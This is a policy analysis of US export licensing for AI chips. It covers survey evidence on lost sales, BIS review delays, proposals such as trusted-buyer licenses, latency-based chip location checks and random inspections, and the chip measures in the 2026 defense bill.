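American companies say they lose customers to competitors because of licensing delays. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) reports the results of a US-China Business Council survey of 31 companies in July 2026. In the survey, 82 percent said suppliers outside the United States offered comparable alternatives to the goods awaiting a license. That includes 64 percent with both Chinese and other foreign alternatives, 9 percent with only Chinese ones and 9 percent with only other foreign ones. Because of delays, 73 percent of companies had lost sales to Chinese competitors, and 36 percent had lost at least tens of millions of dollars.

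The council is an interested party because it represents companies that want to sell to China. The sample is also very small. Zheng doesn't give the number of answers behind the 82 percent, but the percentages in that part of the survey are all consistent with 11 or 22 answers, so the figure may represent nine companies. The respondents came from technology, manufacturing, energy and healthcare, and the survey covered goods of every kind. It is therefore weak evidence about AI chips, for which the Chinese alternatives are much slower and already sold out.

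Khalid uses the 82 percent figure to argue that the licensing system subsidizes China's own suppliers. The argument is sound for a valve or sensor that a German company can deliver quickly, but much weaker for a Rubin rack, which no one outside the reach of American law can supply.

The earlier CSIS survey is more relevant, since most of its respondents were semiconductor companies. More than half said they had lost business because of delays, and 62 percent said delays had damaged customer relationships. But respondents were split on whether their foreign competitors faced similar controls, with 43 percent saying no and 39 percent saying yes.

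How much Nvidia loses when its AI chip exports are blocked depends on the market, because it can sell the blocked racks to other buyers in a shortage but not in a glut. ASML stands to lose more relative to its size, since it expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

Harm to lawful buyers is harder to value, because American export figures don't show losses such as a Malaysian cloud company losing its bank loan. The benefit of delaying another country's AI by a few months is even harder to value reliably. The fifth premise is therefore the least well supported. A government can make that premise easier to defend by reducing the harm, even if it can't measure the benefit.

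### Sparing lawful buyers

Shorter reviews would help buyers and their lenders, who could plan around a known date. BIS already has a 90-day limit but faces no consequence for missing it. Congress could have applications approved automatically once the deadline passes, at the risk of approving difficult cases that officials had not finished checking. CSIS suggests milder steps: a public dashboard or quarterly report on whether BIS meets its deadlines, more licensing officers who understand chips, and permission for career staff to decide routine cases. Some companies now hire law firms with personal connections at BIS just to find out where their applications stand, which smaller companies may not be able to afford.

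BIS should need only modest extra resources to catch up. It handles about 30,500 applications a year, so cutting the average wait from 62 days to its 2023 level of 38 days would mean clearing a backlog of roughly 2,000 applications (30,500 × 24 ÷ 365). After that, it would only need to keep up with new applications. Extra staff would not help with applications that BIS's leaders are deliberately holding.

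Protecting approved orders would mostly help server makers, which have already paid for the parts, and the banks that finance data centers. In November 2026 BIS gave a grace period to some goods already in transit, but not to racks still in the factory. A broader rule could let a seller complete any order it had checked and accepted before the announcement, though some chips would then reach buyers the government no longer trusts. Setting the cutoff at the announcement, rather than when the rule takes effect, would prevent a rush like the one for Chinese germanium in July 2023.

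Such a rule would not release orders that Nvidia chooses to hold. For those, BIS could publish a list of checks and promise not to penalize a seller who completes them honestly. Sellers would have less reason to stop lawful shipments out of fear, but smugglers would learn which documents to forge, so BIS would still need to inspect some buyers itself.

With a trusted-buyer license, a company passes one thorough check and can then receive many shipments, which reduces delays for its customers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the Biden administration's abandoned Diffusion Rule applied a similar idea to whole countries and gave 18 close allies preferential access. The November rule favors companies with American parents. Large cloud companies can afford regular audits more easily than small ones, and a trusted buyer that turns dishonest can divert many chips before anyone notices.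 Companies also need to be able to count on keeping the license. Samsung and SK Hynix began testing Chinese tools after they lost theirs.

Location checks could make it safer to approve sales to less familiar buyers. In one method, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, and the message has to go there and back, so:

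greatest possible distance in kilometers = 100 × reply time in milliseconds

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometers away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. The method depends on a secret key inside the chip, which stops another chip from answering in its place.

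Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026, that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits, Faisal reports. Tracking may put off customers who don't want a foreign company or government to know about their machines. It also can't show who is using a chip, so a server in Malaysia would pass every location check even if a forbidden company were renting it over the internet.

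Unannounced physical inspections are an alternative. If a buyer has diverted 100 of its 1,000 chips, an inspector who picks 20 of the 1,000 at random and looks for them has about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.9²⁰). A buyer that knows the inspection date could borrow chips to fill the gaps.

Buyers can also protect themselves by stockpiling, but AI servers are expensive to hold in reserve. A cloud company that installs ten $4 million racks a month would need $120 million of spare racks to cover three months. If the racks lose a quarter of their value each year and borrowing costs 10 percent (both assumed), the stockpile costs $42 million a year. In a shortage, another buyer could also have used those idle racks. Stockpiling cheap parts such as power regulators makes more sense. A second source, such as Google's chips, helps when Nvidia itself stops deliveries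 but not when the US government stops them.

### The chip bills before Congress

Congress is close to making some of these controls harder to reverse. On December 8, 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defense bill, which includes three measures on chips. Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote on it that week. The bill would still need Senate approval and the president's signature, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

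| Measure | Main effect | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and lets Congress block licenses for other advanced chips | ban of at least 18 months; 30 days for Congress to act on a license |
| Chip Security Act | requires location tracking or inventory checks for exported AI chips | within a year of becoming law, in the March 2026 version |
| MATCH Act | presses allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking tools to China | 150 days for allies to comply |

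The table combines Faisal's summary with the committee text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). The November rule currently requires a license for remote access to AI chips, and the bill would also write that requirement into law.

The measures had been in preparation for months. Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains when lawmakers moved to add them to the defense bill in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The sponsors still needed the approval of Senator Tim Scott, who gave it on December 3, the day Huang testified before his committee. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the final push to bipartisan criticism of Huang and of Nvidia's compliance with export law. A year earlier, Nvidia had lobbied successfully against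 a similar measure.

The ban on Blackwell chips would change little at first, because BIS already applies a presumption of denial to licenses to sell them to China. Its main effect would be to stop the president from offering those chips in trade talks. That serves the goal of denying China the chips, but a government that wants concessions from Beijing needs to be able to lift the restriction in return.

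Congress's power to block other licenses could slow lawful sales. If every license had to wait out the 30 days after BIS's decision, a 62-day review would stretch to 92 days. Exporters want shorter reviews, and the bill would then lengthen them, at least for the chips it covers.

Location checks would arrive slowly. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department a year to require some security measure and lets it choose among tracking, audits and other methods. It allows two years to study stronger measures and up to two more to require them. If the bill becomes law in December 2026, those stronger measures might not be compulsory until the end of 2030, several chip generations later. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that the text specifies "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random.

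An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have banned ASML and other toolmakers from servicing restricted machines in China. Negotiators softened it to require American permission instead. Chris McGuire, the former US official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the act would still stop exports to China of several important tools that use American technology. SMIC could use these tools to make more AI chips, so blocking them could prolong Huawei's shortage. But the act depends heavily on the Dutch and Japanese governments, whose companies would lose the sales.
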